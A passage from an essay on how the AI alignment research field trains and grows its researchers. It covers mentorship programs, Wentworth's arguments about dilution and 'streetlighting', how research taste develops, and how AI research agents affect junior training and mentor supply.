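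The remaining proposals concern what fellows learn. Technical fellows could contribute to a large shared codebase, as they would at a company. Governance fellows could work inside congressional offices or government agencies, since much of what they need to know about institutions is tacit. Interviewees also wanted researchers to learn more about forecasting, the economics of computing and the arguments for different research agendas. Programs would have to protect time for this, because MATS fellows tended to skip such discussions when they had project deadlines.

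### The dispute over dilution

Critics of rapid growth worry about which ideas will spread in a larger field. In *The Median Researcher Problem*, the alignment theorist John Wentworth (2024) argued that roughly average researchers, rather than the best ones, determine which ideas spread through a science. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, badly analyzed papers will spread even though the best researchers can see their flaws.

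Suppose a field has 600 researchers, and three-quarters of them can see that a popular method is flawed. It then adds 1,200 newcomers, of whom only a quarter can see this. The share who see the flaw falls from 75% to 42%, so the method may keep attracting citations and grants even though no experienced researcher has changed their mind.

This example weights everyone's opinion equally. One commenter objected that influence is probably concentrated in a minority who publish in the leading journals and train many of the students. If each experienced researcher has three times the influence of a newcomer, people who see the flaw still have 55% of the influence. The danger therefore depends on whether newcomers can recognize good judgment in others and follow it.

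Wentworth's main example was the replication crisis, in which researchers in psychology and some other fields often failed to reproduce the results of well-known experiments. He suggested that students in the affected fields scored lower on intelligence tests. Commenters thought this was weak evidence. Psychologists had heard warnings about unpublished negative results since the late 1950s, and one commenter remembered a researcher who knew the work was shaky but felt that this was how the field worked. If incentives were the cause, more capable recruits would have behaved in much the same way.

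Another commenter pointed out that engineers can tell good work from bad by whether the machine works, so average engineers copy the best ones. Alignment researchers get only some of this feedback. They can quickly test a method on current models, but nobody can yet check whether it will work on far more capable systems, so popular opinion could matter most on that question. Chu and Evans's finding that large fields keep citing the same famous papers fits Wentworth's argument, but it doesn't show that average researchers are responsible.

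In December 2024 Wentworth argued in a harsher essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, that most alignment researchers work on problems because those problems are easy. He called this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is so hard, sees that she has made no progress and switches subjects. Bob has modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field has kept the person with the easier problem, even though nobody behaved badly. Postwar physics departments had similar incentives when they favored research that could supply thesis topics.

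Wentworth also thinks people avoid hard problems. A newcomer may glimpse the central difficulty, find nowhere to start, and switch to a simpler version. They can then justify the switch by saying, for example, that the work will help with near-term systems, which will solve the rest. He proposes recruiting people with about the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

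Wentworth was partly wrong about the cause. He blamed recruitment through student clubs, which he thought brought in mostly typical science undergraduates. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. The argument about incentives applies to professionals too. The same commenter agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some to have one or two years to explore instead of six-month grants.

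Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people do good work anyway. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that expecting alignment to be different would set a very high standard. Wentworth answered that the amount of bad work bothered him less than bad ideas being the most successful ones in alignment. His critic pointed to the history of AI. Many academics disliked the early language model GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with size, yet the approach succeeded. Evidently, a minority with money and computing power can make progress while the average researcher works on something else.

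Other critics denied that anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists list different problems, and many leading research agendas from 2018 have since made little progress. One commenter guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with doomed or irrelevant problems as by choosing easy ones. If so, the field should try many approaches and drop those that fail, which takes more people than Wentworth's small community would have.

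Both sides also cite the shortage of time. Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times longer than it seems to have. Another commenter thought that if powerful AI is at most five years away, a completely new approach has little chance of adoption, so researchers should improve methods for the systems that companies are already building.

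Supporters of faster growth think the field has barely tried. One commenter on *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment* wanted "many more researchers and money, fast". If only a few hundred people have worked on a problem, their failure to solve it is little evidence of how hard it is. A contributor to the 2024 MATS study compared alignment to the period when, in Paul Dirac's words, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work", and thought a great deal of routine science remained to be done.

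This is a good argument for adding iterators to productive agendas, but adding people doesn't guarantee more variety. A well-funded group called Resolution is hiring widely. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worries that it could become the center of the field but leave newcomers little room for their own ideas if it mainly wants people for research directions it has already defined.

Much of the disagreement could be tested. Someone could test whose opinion matters by asking experienced researchers and recent entrants to rate the same new papers, then checking three years later whose ratings better predicted which ideas spread. If the newcomers' ratings did, that would strongly support Wentworth's theory. A funder could test his remedy by giving physics postdocs and ordinary fellows two years on the same hard problem, with no pressure to publish. One commenter asked whether anyone had checked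 that physicists make progress on such problems or just "stare at the sheer cliff for longer".

The results would be hard to judge because the two sides disagree about what counts as progress. Another commenter suggested funding research according to forecasts of how highly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, would rate it in five years. That would persuade only people who trust the institute, but a funder could add a second judge from the opposing camp and prioritize projects that both would probably respect.

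### How researchers say taste develops

According to the 2024 MATS study, iterators develop taste by running many experiments while following the field's discussions, and they gradually get better at choosing what to try next. Experienced iterators make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out. The study's examples of iterators include Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both well known for their work on interpretability, so taste, in its account, isn't limited to connectors.

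Newcomers can copy the habit of predicting results by writing down what they expect before each experiment. They will find out how often they are wrong, and a mentor can ask about the reasoning behind a wrong prediction. This gives quick feedback on the choice of experiments but much less on the choice of problems, because a series of experiments can go exactly as predicted and still not matter.

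Connectors need more of other people's time than iterators do. Interviewees said that connectors refine their ideas by regularly arguing with a range of experts, and that studying and running experiments are not enough. Connectors are also more likely than iterators to get stuck on their first idea, so they need people who will challenge it. Those people are busy, and many work in offices that newcomers can't enter. The study concluded that a program shouldn't put much weight on a connector's early output.

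Experts also need a long time to recognize a promising connector. The method with the most support was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. Only a few interviewees thought general intelligence or a programming test would identify one.

Wentworth has tried to train people and concluded that there is no substitute for years of technical study. He thinks people usually find an approach to a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand, then borrowing the tools that worked there. He also considers high intelligence necessary, but thinks someone who stays motivated could in principle learn most of the technical background alone. He recommends practicing on unfamiliar problems, preferably outside AI.

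Some teachers try to train people for the moment when they would give up. One commenter gives students problems with no obvious starting point and asks them to think aloud. The students usually go quiet when they reach the hard part, which is when the commenter believes the real thinking begins. In a workshop Wentworth mentions, participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. They reliably invented an assumption that made the puzzle easier, then insisted the puzzle was impossible without it.

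These exercises let a teacher see a mistake within minutes, whereas a bad choice of research problem may take years to show. There is no evidence yet that people who do well at the exercises become better at choosing research problems. A program could easily test this by offering them to a random half of its fellows.

### What AI research agents change

AI systems now do much of the work that juniors used to learn on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models.

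People still have to step in often. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task alone would finish a five-task project without help only about 2% of the time. Longer tasks also need more attention. In OpenAI's data for January to July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

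Agents could relieve the shortage of mentors by answering routine questions. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now do that work. A fellow who gets an agent's help with a software bug can spend the weekly hour with a mentor discussing which experiment to run and why. Agents can also help fellows run more experiments, and so test their judgment more often. If organizations need fewer people to carry out experiments, they also need fewer mentors.

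Agents may make the shortage worse if using them well takes experience. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite. Judgment seems to matter for scientists too. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. The academics followed up on about a third of requests, asking for clarification, checks or revisions, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

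A senior researcher may therefore get more from an agent than from a beginner, and hire fewer beginners. Teichman's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more demand for taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. But people with those abilities usually started out doing junior work. If every organization stops hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, they will save money for a few years and then have no new senior people to hire.

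The growth equation provides a way to compare these effects. In the earlier example, training takes four years and each mentor produces one future mentor per year. If agents shorten training to three years, the field would grow at the same rate even if each mentor produced a quarter fewer future mentors. If training still takes four years, any drop in that number slows growth. Nobody has measured either effect, but a program could start by recording how long its fellows take to become independent with and without heavy use of agents.

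Access to computing may also separate newcomers from established researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. From January 2027, MATS is offering each fellow $24,000 for computing over the whole program, an amount the median OpenAI researcher would use in ten days. Fellows who can't afford to use agents on that scale will have trouble learning to manage them.

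Agents could also make streetlighting worse. A commenter on Wentworth's essay expected AI models to be much better at ordinary safety experiments than at the core problems Wentworth cares about. If so, researchers who rely on agents will make visible progress fastest on questions that were already tractable. Ngo worries that Resolution, which plans to automate alignment research, could speed up the technology that alignment researchers are trying to make safe, because a system that can do alignment research is very similar to one that can make AI more capable.

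Programs can reserve some junior work for people even when an agent would do it faster. A fellow could plan an experiment and predict its result alone before letting an agent run it, then look for the agent's mistakes before a mentor points them out. This reduces output somewhat, so organizations under pressure to publish will be tempted to skip it. Funders who want more mentors in 2030 may have to pay for the training separately from the research.
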